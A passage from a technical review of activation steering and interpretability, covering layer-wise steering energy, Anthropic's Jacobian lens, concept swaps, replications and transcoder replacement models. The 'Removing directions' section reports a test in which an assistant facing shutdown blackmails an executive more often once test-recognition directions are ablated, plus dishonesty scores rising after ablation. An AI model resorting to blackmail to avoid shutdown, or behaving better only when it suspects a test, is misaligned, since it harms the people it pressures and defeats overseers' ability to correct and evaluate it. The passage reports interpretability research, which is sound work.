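In the experiments, the surrogate set only the relative sizes of the pushes at different layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph found the overall strength by trial on the full GPT-2-large, adjusting it until the real concept score had moved by the target amount. They did the same for the competing plans. The surrogate's plan used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset and at every target. Equal pushes at all layers typically needed two to five times as much. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much,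 and pushing at a single early or random layer often took even more.

Energy grows with the square of the push's size, so a saving of two to five times shrinks the push by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2. In a linear system, the saving depends on how much the gain varies across layers. The uniform plan uses 1 + (s/m)² times as much energy as the best plan, where m is the mean gain over the layers and s is its standard deviation. A saving of two to five times therefore implies a standard deviation one to two times the mean. With gains that uneven, pushing only at the most responsive layer might have come close to the surrogate's plan, as it did in the example, but the main comparisons don't include this option.

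Measuring energy in raw units also affects the plan. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations grow substantially with depth. If we measure each push relative to the activation length nₖ, the best plan becomes proportional to nₖ²hₖ. If two layers have equal gains but one has activations twice as long, that layer would get four times the push.

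A researcher could also get the gains without a reduced model. One backward pass from the final score gives its derivative with respect to the activations at every layer, and multiplying each derivative by vₖ gives the exact first-order gain for that prompt. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez use derivatives this way to predict how pushes change the score for "Madrid" against "London" after "The capital of Spain is". Their predictions worked within a limited range of push sizes and failed beyond it. A fixed plan therefore doesn't require compression to 32 dimensions. A small state model is more useful when the pushes must respond to the activations during the run, as in feedback control.

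### Larger pushes in newer networks

No one appears to have directly replicated the gain-curve test on a current network. The closest work examines the test's assumptions, and the main difficulty is push size. The main gain test uses pushes of 0.1, with additional runs between 0.01 and 0.5. *RAPTOR* (2026) looked for the smallest push at each layer that would satisfy a trained classifier. The median was usually in the single digits to low tens, and some cases needed far more. The networks and activation sizes differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but practical steering probably uses much larger pushes than the gain test.

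Jing and colleagues show that a larger push can reverse the pattern over depth. They added random noise to LLaMA-2-7B at different layers and measured the resulting change relative to the size of the activations. When the noise was 0.0001 of the activation size, the change grew with depth wherever they added the noise. At 0.01, noise added at an early layer still grew, but noise added at the middle and late layers shrank, and the activations turned back towards their original direction. A surrogate based on derivatives describes only the behaviour seen with the smaller noise.

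Limited numerical precision can distort measurements made with very small pushes. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a reasoning model's response grew almost exactly in proportion to the push, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, but 16-bit arithmetic limited how small a push could be measured. Near 1, that format can't represent steps much below 0.0005, and the smaller noise level used by Jing and colleagues was below that. They argue that the smooth transition between the two patterns rules out a numerical artefact. They also used random directions, and concept directions may behave differently.

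In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activations at the second layer of Gemma-2-9B towards various directions and measured the response near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the response rose quickly. This rise began at a smaller angle along concept directions than along mixtures of two concepts. The result held in five other networks with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. When the response starts out this flat, the gain for a small push underestimates the effect of a larger one.

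In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors that worked in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were much larger than the networks' natural activation changes, and pushes of natural size did almost nothing. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as lying in separate basins that pull nearby states inward. Steering moves activations from one basin to another, and adjusting the strength to complete this move made words in a target language more likely than a fixed strength did. A linear surrogate has no basins, so it can't predict the strength at which such a move happens.

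The evidence on whether one plan can work for many prompts is more encouraging, though only for some layers. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring the overlap between their strongest response directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the overlap reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same subject scored only about 0.5. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering the same layers for every prompt worked less well than choosing layers for each prompt, and that the gap widened as the number of layers rose from three to five.

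### From a concept score to generated text

Nettasinghe and Joseph measure success by a score inside the network. They don't test whether a plan that raises this score by 0.2 makes the text noticeably less toxic or more positive, or whether a low-energy plan damages fluency less.

Experiments with generated text confirm that the distribution of steering strength over layers matters. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) used a bell-shaped schedule, strongest near the middle of the network, to stop models from contradicting their own beliefs under pressure. It raised the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20.8 to 38.0. With the same total strength, it also beat uniform, random and block-shaped schedules on that model and on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The schedule needed no surrogate, only a search for its centre and width, so it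 would be a harder baseline for the minimum-energy plan to beat than a uniform push.

Spreading the push across layers doesn't always help. In Góral and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering at the best single layer scored 40.7 and the bell-shaped schedule scored 32.9. When Kunda and colleagues steered at every layer instead of one, the requested writing styles appeared more often in Qwen (81.2% against 64.7%), slightly more often in Gemma (34.3% against 32.0%) and less often in Mistral (35.4% against 42.5%). A gain curve might explain these differences, but nobody seems to have checked.

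Simpler methods can also predict which layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the network's own output matrix to the activations at each layer to measure how easily a concept can be read there. The method needs no training, and Billa tested it on 24 pairs of concepts in five networks, from Pythia-2.8B to an 8-billion-weight Llama. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* instead measures how closely a concept's activation differences point in the same direction at the end of the prompt. Steering was much more likely to work well at layers where they agreed strongly, according to a language model that judged the output.

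## Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts

Nettasinghe and Joseph use a separate surrogate for each prompt and average only the resulting gain curves. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average the Jacobians themselves, producing one matrix per layer that can be used on any prompt. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. A researcher can compare an activation with these directions to see which words it matches most closely, or push the activation along them. The paper is from Anthropic, and most of its experiments use the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

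### One direction per token

For layer ℓ, the averaged matrix is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or any later one. The average is over these pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the network's training data. It includes later positions because a concept in the activations may only affect a word that comes several tokens later.

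To read an activation, we multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the network's own final steps: a normalization, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives each token a score. J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. If u_w is the row of W_U for token w, the token's direction is

v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w

and its score is roughly the inner product of v_w with the activation. The final normalization also multiplies each number by a learned factor, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact direction with these factors included. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that the averaged vector is the steepest steering direction across contexts, to first order. For a small push of fixed length, no other direction raises the token's score more on average.

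Fitting the lens takes as many backward passes per passage as a single-prompt Jacobian, but each pass covers every layer at once. *jspace-lenses*, an open release that includes Llama 3.1 8B, instead estimates the matrix from 32 random projections and 1,000 prompts. With the original method, a lens fitted to only 10 passages on Sonnet 4.5 beat the older lenses described below, and more passages brought modest gains. Researchers can also download ready-made lenses for open models from *jacobian lens*, a collection produced with Anthropic's library.

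### Exchanging one concept for another

The simplest intervention adds αv_w to the activation. Ablation removes the activation's component along v_w. The paper's main experiments use a third operation, which swaps the amounts of two concepts and leaves everything perpendicular to both their directions unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The first two numbers equal 3 times the spider direction plus 1 times the ant direction. Exchanging the 3 and the 1 gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). In general, if V is the matrix with the two directions as columns, the new activation is

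h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two coordinates c, and σ swaps them. The inner products of the activation with the two directions are 3.6 and 2.8, which would make "ant" look almost as strong as "spider". The overlap between the directions makes these values so close, and the pseudoinverse corrects for it.

The activation also determines the size of the push, which is the difference between the two coordinates times the difference between the two directions. If the first concept is barely present, the coordinates are nearly equal and the swap does almost nothing. The swap can also affect other concepts. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so many other tokens' directions overlap with the two in the swap, and their scores change too.

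### What the swaps changed

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens readout at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the network's top choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

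The spider direction might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, they also swapped the answers at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept.

Another control tested whether any representation of the concept would work as well as the J-lens directions. For each intermediate concept, they computed a difference-in-means vector without the lens and split it into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Yet across 90 prompts, swapping along this part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their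 original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-lens directions.

The contrast was larger when the task was to think of an item in a category and name it. With pushes of equal size, swapping along the J-lens part of a concept vector brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder. Swapping along pure J-lens directions succeeded in 88%. Most of the length of an ordinary difference-in-means vector may therefore come from components that hardly affect the network's reports.

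The same swap can also work for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the network's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. At the original strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Swaps failed more often where the original concept's direction was weak in the activation, as expected from the formula for the swap. It is unclear whether the network handles small numbers in some other way or represents them along directions that don't match single tokens.

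Some behaviour did not respond to swaps at all. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages in various languages and replaced the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet 4.5 said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in its language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, swapping the number of characters in a line changed the count the network reported, but not where it broke the line. A researcher who checked only the network's answers about a text would overestimate how much the swap had changed.

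### Removing directions

The ablation result is more directly relevant to safety. In one test scenario, an AI assistant finds compromising information about an executive who plans to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake" and "fictional", from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The network then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

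They conclude that recognizing the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the ablation also makes the words themselves harder to produce, and the network reasons in writing before it acts. The change could therefore come from sentences missing from that written reasoning, even if the network never silently recognized the test beforehand.

An experiment on Haiku 4.5 has a stronger control. Gurnee and colleagues trained the network to write ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task and asks for them. Its average dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tests without interruptions. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal in the original network, which lacked this training, left its score at 0.25, so the removal alone doesn't explain the rise. On a second set of tests, the removal reversed only part of the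 improvement and made the original network somewhat more deceptive.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn intermediate activations into words. The logit lens applies the final normalization and W_U directly, which is the same as replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, so it leaves out whatever later layers do to the activation. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant term at each layer to predict the network's final output.

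Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the concepts best on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On the two-step prompts, ablating a concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating its direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often on all three sizes of Claude.

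The ranking was different for predicting the next token, where the tuned lens was best and the J-lens worst through most of the network. So the lens that best predicted the network's output didn't give the best directions for changing it. Unlike the Jacobian, the tuned lens can use anything in the activation that correlates with the final answer. On a prompt that requires the network to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

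In the ablation test, logit-lens and tuned-lens directions had about half the effect of J-lens directions, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in stating that these two lenses are largely useless for intervention. The J-lens's advantage in reading is not always large either. On the Italian model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found 25 prompts with a suppressed answer using the J-lens and 21 using the logit lens in the middle layers. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

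The J-lens has no direction for a word that spans several tokens. For "blackmail", it can show only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. They collected passages that stop just before a given word, averaged the activations there, subtracted the average for the other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma explains why this could resemble an averaged Jacobian. If activations x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, and g(x) is the probability of the word, then

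average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

We can estimate the right-hand side from ordinary runs, without any pushes. In one dimension with g(x) = ax, it is aσ²/σ², which is the slope a. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the probability of a word depends on more than one activation, so the result is only an approximation. In the earlier network with two units that always agree, Σ has no inverse. The template lens makes Σ invertible by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, as FishBack does with G, but that adds no information about the two units' separate effects.

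In tests, swaps along template directions worked about as well as J-lens swaps for single-token concepts and clearly better for longer ones. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German.

### What the average loses

Suppose a push raises an output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 0, so an averaged Jacobian predicts that the push does nothing, even though it changes the output by 1 every time. If a push instead raises the output by 5 in one context out of ten and does nothing in the rest, the average is 0.5, which is wrong in all ten contexts.

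The average can still give a reliable direction. Suppose a token's score has the gradient (1, 3) on half the prompts and (1, −3) on the others. The average is (1, 0), and a push of length 1 along it raises the score by 1 on every prompt. A push of the same length along (1, 3) would raise the score by 3.16 on the first half but lower it by 2.53 on the second. The average direction has about a third of the effect of each prompt's own gradient, but it raises the score on both halves.

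In Ostrow and colleagues' mathematical description, the J-lens favours directions along which small pushes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions, and have consistent effects across contexts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, likewise interpret the lens as an average over the outputs that an activation may lead to, and analyse the bias of this approximation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) examines why the same direction has more influence in some contexts than in others, a difference the average leaves out.

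Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in which the effect changes sign. Their prompts imply a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. The network is told either to name the country or to name a different one. They removed the implied concept's J-lens direction on 63 such items. At late layers, this made the network less likely to say the word under both instructions, as the lens predicts. At earlier layers, the removal had hardly any effect when the network was told to name the concept, but it made the network about five times as likely to say the word when told to avoid it. Removing the direction of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The network apparently uses the early representation of France to avoid saying "France", so removing that representation makes the word more likely, which is the opposite of the average effect.

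The average over later positions also hides when an effect occurs. When Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" throughout a user's message, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it said which thought someone had implanted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the lens has no position index, so the researcher has to choose where to intervene. A lens fitted to 128-token passages may also miss effects that appear only in long conversations.

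### Reviews and replications

Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace, a limited store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They accept the swaps as causal evidence and consider averaging the central idea of the method. They are more cautious about the comparison with the brain, whose workspace depends on sustained recurrent activity that a transformer largely lacks. They also suspect that the paper's estimate of about 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens may describe the same thing. If so, ablating one token's direction could leave much of the concept in place. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability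 at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the same collection.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* rejects the wider interpretation and says the lens-based measure is unfalsifiable as a tracker of consciousness. That criticism doesn't affect steering with the directions, because each swap has a particular predicted answer and can fail, as 116 of the 192 did.

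Replications on small open networks are mixed. The post *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested, even after the J-lens was refitted on 150 passages. The J-lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so part of this result is unsurprising, but on GPT-2 it lost even on the task that should have favoured it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reran the causal experiments on networks that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. In those networks, asking about a concept did not bring it into the lens readout, although it had on Sonnet 4.5.

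*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, provides the most detailed test of steering. It covers two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 networks with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Measured responses to small pushes matched the averaged Jacobian to within about 2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the swap from France to China changed the answer to a question about France's continent from Europe (probability 0.88) to Asia (0.90).

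The control was a question about Germany's capital, with the same swap in place. On the 7B network, the probability of Beijing stayed near 0.005. On the 1.5B network, the probability of Berlin fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B the answer changed from Berlin to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The swap probably affected these last two networks because the directions for European countries overlap, so an activation for Germany has a substantial France coordinate that the swap exchanges.

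*JLence* did not reproduce the separation between what a network says about a text and how it continues the text. On Gemma-2-9B, the swap from Spanish to French changed both the stated language and the language of the continuation to French. Ablation was not clearly selective either. Removing 40 directions derived from the averaged Jacobian reduced multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for a random set of the same size. The random set did more damage to simpler tasks, 43% against 17%, so the J-lens directions were not equivalent to random ones. *JLence* attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to network size and to its simpler method of choosing directions to remove.

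## Transcoders and replacement models

The surrogates described so far are linear, but real networks are not, partly because the neurons in their MLP blocks switch on and off as the input changes. A transcoder is a nonlinear surrogate for an MLP block. It consists of thousands of features that people can often interpret, so a researcher could choose an intervention by its meaning and use the transcoder to predict the effect.

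### From representation to computation

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for features that combine several neurons. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If one direction stands for Polish surnames, its presence in the sum shows that the network represents a Polish surname at that point.

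A sparse autoencoder can show what information a network's activations contain, but not what the network computes from that information. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, consider one autoencoder before an MLP block and another after it. An experiment on one prompt might show that a Polish-surname feature before the block activates some feature after it. But the autoencoders can't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames activate it on other prompts, because the block and all its neurons still lie between the two sets of features. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, so it can take the block's place.

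Suppose a block outputs the absolute value of its input, so that 3 and −3 both become 3. An autoencoder can reconstruct this output perfectly with one feature, the size of the number, but we can't use that feature to predict how the output would change if we raised the input. A transcoder needs two features, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and both add to the output. It correctly predicts that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1 if the input is 3 and lowers it by 1 if the input is −3.

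### How a transcoder works

If x is the input to the MLP block, a basic transcoder has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc compares x with one direction per feature, and the ReLU function sets all negative results to zero. The list z then contains the activation of every feature. The decoder W_dec multiplies each feature's output direction by its activation and adds up the results. There are usually far more features than numbers in x, but only a few are active at once. Training minimizes

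‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A sparse autoencoder can use the same architecture and loss, with x in place of MLP(x).

This structure makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. If feature i writes along the direction dᵢ, and a later feature j reads along eⱼ, then the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

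zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues also apply the product to the embeddings of single tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which identifies it as a surname feature without any example text.

The penalty on z makes the transcoder underestimate a feature's contribution whenever the feature is active. If the right activation is 3 and λ is 1, training minimizes (3 − z)² + z, which gives z = 2.5. Newer transcoders mostly avoid this error by separating the choice of active features from their strength. A TopK transcoder keeps only the k largest activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the number of active features, called L0, rather than their strength. It uses JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise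 sets it to zero.

JumpReLU's output jumps at its threshold, which is a drawback for predicting the effects of small pushes. With a threshold of 1, raising a feature's pre-activation from 0.99 to 1.01 changes its activation from 0 to 1.01, whereas the real block's output changes smoothly.

A larger penalty coefficient λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but increases the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary can reduce both, but its features tend to be more specific. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. To steer the network towards or away from that word, a researcher would have to find and adjust a group of features.

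Transcoders model a network's computation, and this doesn't seem to make their features harder to understand than those of sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. They also swapped single MLP blocks for transcoders in three networks with up to 1.4 billion weights. At the same sparsity, the networks predicted the next token about as well as with sparse autoencoders, or better.

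### Features that write to several layers

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block from that block's input alone. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W₁→ℓ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer ℓ.

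The cross-layer transcoder is designed this way because networks often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read but may skip steps that the network takes.

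Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, because a network with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders instead of L. A 60-layer network needs 1,830 instead of 60. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on a single H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. The estimate for the larger network assumes more features and training data.

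The largest open collection, Gemma Scope 2, reflects these constraints. Google DeepMind (2025) released it in December with per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, but with cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. Many of the transcoders also have a skip connection, an extra matrix that carries the linear part of the block's computation directly from input to output, so the features only need to represent the rest.

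### Replacing every MLP block

In a full replacement model, transcoders replace every MLP block, while the attention layers run as usual. The first transcoder receives the same input as the block it replaces, but its error changes the residual stream. The next transcoder therefore receives a slightly wrong input, of a kind it was not trained on, and adds its own error.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research network had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

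For the research network, the full replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the network was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80%. This excluded easy tokens, which make up much of ordinary text, so the match rate would probably be higher on an unfiltered sample. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also gives about 50% for cross-layer replacement, but describes it as a share of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection, and does not mention the filter.

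Small errors can have this result because they accumulate across the research network's 17 MLP blocks. If replacing each block had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the chance of it staying the same through all 17 replacements would be 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. The real errors aren't independent, but a replacement model can still be accurate at each layer and unreliable as a whole.

### A local model that always matches

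To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the network there. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, set out the steps in detail for an image generator, and the procedure for a language model is much the same:

1. Run the network on the prompt. Record the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization steps and the output y* of each MLP block.
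2. Swap each MLP block for its transcoder, and hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.
3. Calculate each transcoder's output ŷ* on this prompt, and add the error y* − ŷ* to its layer as a constant.

The second step makes one feature's effect on another's input linear, and attribution graphs are based on this linearity. The local replacement model lets features switch on and off, whereas Golden's detached Jacobian also fixes the gates in the MLP blocks.

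Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, write the resulting update as an equation. If x is the residual stream after attention, the next layer receives

x + ŷ + (y* − ŷ*)

On the recorded prompt, ŷ equals ŷ*, so the two terms cancel and leave x + y*, the network's own update. The first layer's input is correct, so its output is also correct, and the same holds for each later layer in turn.

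This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. Suppose an MLP block squares its input, and a transcoder with one feature approximates it as 4·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 3, the block outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 8, so the local model adds a fixed correction of 1 to match the block exactly. If we then increase x to 3.5, the block's output rises by 3.25 to 12.25, but the local model's rises by only 2 to 11. A transcoder that always outputs 0 would have an error of 9 at x = 3. Its local model would also match the block exactly there, but it would predict that changing x never changes the output.

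Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation. This overstates the local model's accuracy, because even a first-order Taylor approximation has the correct slope as well as the correct value. In the example, the true slope at x = 3 is 6, so the Jacobian predicts a rise of 3 for the half-unit push, much closer to the actual 3.25 than the local model's 2. The training loss compares outputs, not slopes, so a transcoder learns the right slope only where the training data contain enough similar inputs to determine it.

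Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobian of each MLP block in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder. The agreement came mostly from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron in the real block. In the late layers, keeping only the most active real neurons, with no training, matched the block's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

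This result is a reason to trust neuron features more than others when predicting the effect of a push. It doesn't make transcoders useless for steering, because neuron features account for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of most of the networks examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only neuron features reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start, but their counts support a weaker claim. In their widest transcoder, with about a million features, 22,000 features had a close match in a second training run. Only about half of those were neuron features, or about three quarters when weighted by how often the features are active.

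The other features can still be useful for finding specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best feature or neuron for each phrase contained that phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with single neurons.

### Fidelity since 2025

Replacement models have done best where much of the original network stays in place. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested them on CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP divides an image into patches and processes each as a token, along with a summary token that it uses to classify the image. Its ViT-B/32 version originally had an accuracy of 61.7% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. Accuracy stayed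 at 61.7% when they replaced all 12 MLP blocks for the summary token alone, and was 62.1% when they replaced only the last five blocks for every token. It fell to 51.1% when they replaced every block for every token.

The cross-layer transcoder in this test explained 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs (R² = 0.91). Because R² is based on squared lengths, the unexplained 9% corresponds to a typical error about 30% as long as the output's typical deviation from its mean.

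A version of CLIP with smaller patches, ViT-B/16, did much better. With a JumpReLU transcoder replacing every block for every token, its accuracy on 100 categories of ImageNet fell only from 84.3% to 83.1%. This may be the best result for a complete replacement, but accuracy is a looser test than agreement with the original network. Accuracy stays the same if the replacement model gets some images wrong that the network got right, and an equal number right that the network got wrong.

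Tsui and colleagues tested a cross-layer transcoder on ESM2-8M, a six-layer network that reads protein sequences. Separate classifiers that identified a protein's family from the network's final MLP output had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92. With the transcoder's output instead, the score was 0.82, or 89% of the original. On predicting the effects of mutations, the replacement model kept 82% of the original performance. But in both tests, every layer received the real network's attention outputs. When the replacement model had to compute its own attention, performance fell substantially.

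They also used the replacement models to steer ESM2 towards new protein variants, and compared these with variants from per-layer transcoders. The variants from cross-layer transcoders scored better in 71% of comparisons when each layer read the real network's activations, 61% when only the attention outputs were real, and 57% when no activations were. More accurate inputs therefore seem to have helped with steering as well as prediction, although a trained neural network, rather than a laboratory test, scored the variants.

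Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for FLUX.1, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it in steps. When the transcoders replaced 32 MLP blocks, the images kept their overall composition but fine details changed. These blocks belong to the first 16 of the generator's 57 layers, so most of the network was unchanged. The transcoders also needed the current step number as an input, because the activations change as the noise disappears. Without it, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

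In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is far higher than Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because these prompts came from one group of memory tasks, whereas Anthropic used varied text and left out the easy tokens. The 98.7% figure is also informative only if the replacement model ran without its errors added back, since with that correction it would score close to 100% on any prompt.

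The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones varies. They were clearly better in Anthropic's tests and on protein families, where the per-layer F1 score was only 0.50. For mutations the difference was small, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.38. In the full replacement of ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, per-layer transcoders were more accurate (53.9% against 51.1%). Because cross-layer transcoders need more compute, per-layer ones are a reasonable choice for a large network.

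A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski built one from the network's own neurons by keeping the most active ones for each token, typically about 50, and multiplying their combined output by a trained matrix. In several networks, it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did but changed the next-token probabilities less, as measured by KL divergence. Part of this advantage may come from its training, which directly reduced the KL divergence as well as the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their transcoders this way, and doing so more widely might remove the difference.

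### What the reconstruction error contains

Some of the error is a side effect of training. For example, the penalty on z leads to underestimated activations. Another part of the error is information for which the transcoder has no feature. Ameisen and colleagues call this missing information "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept the network may represent.

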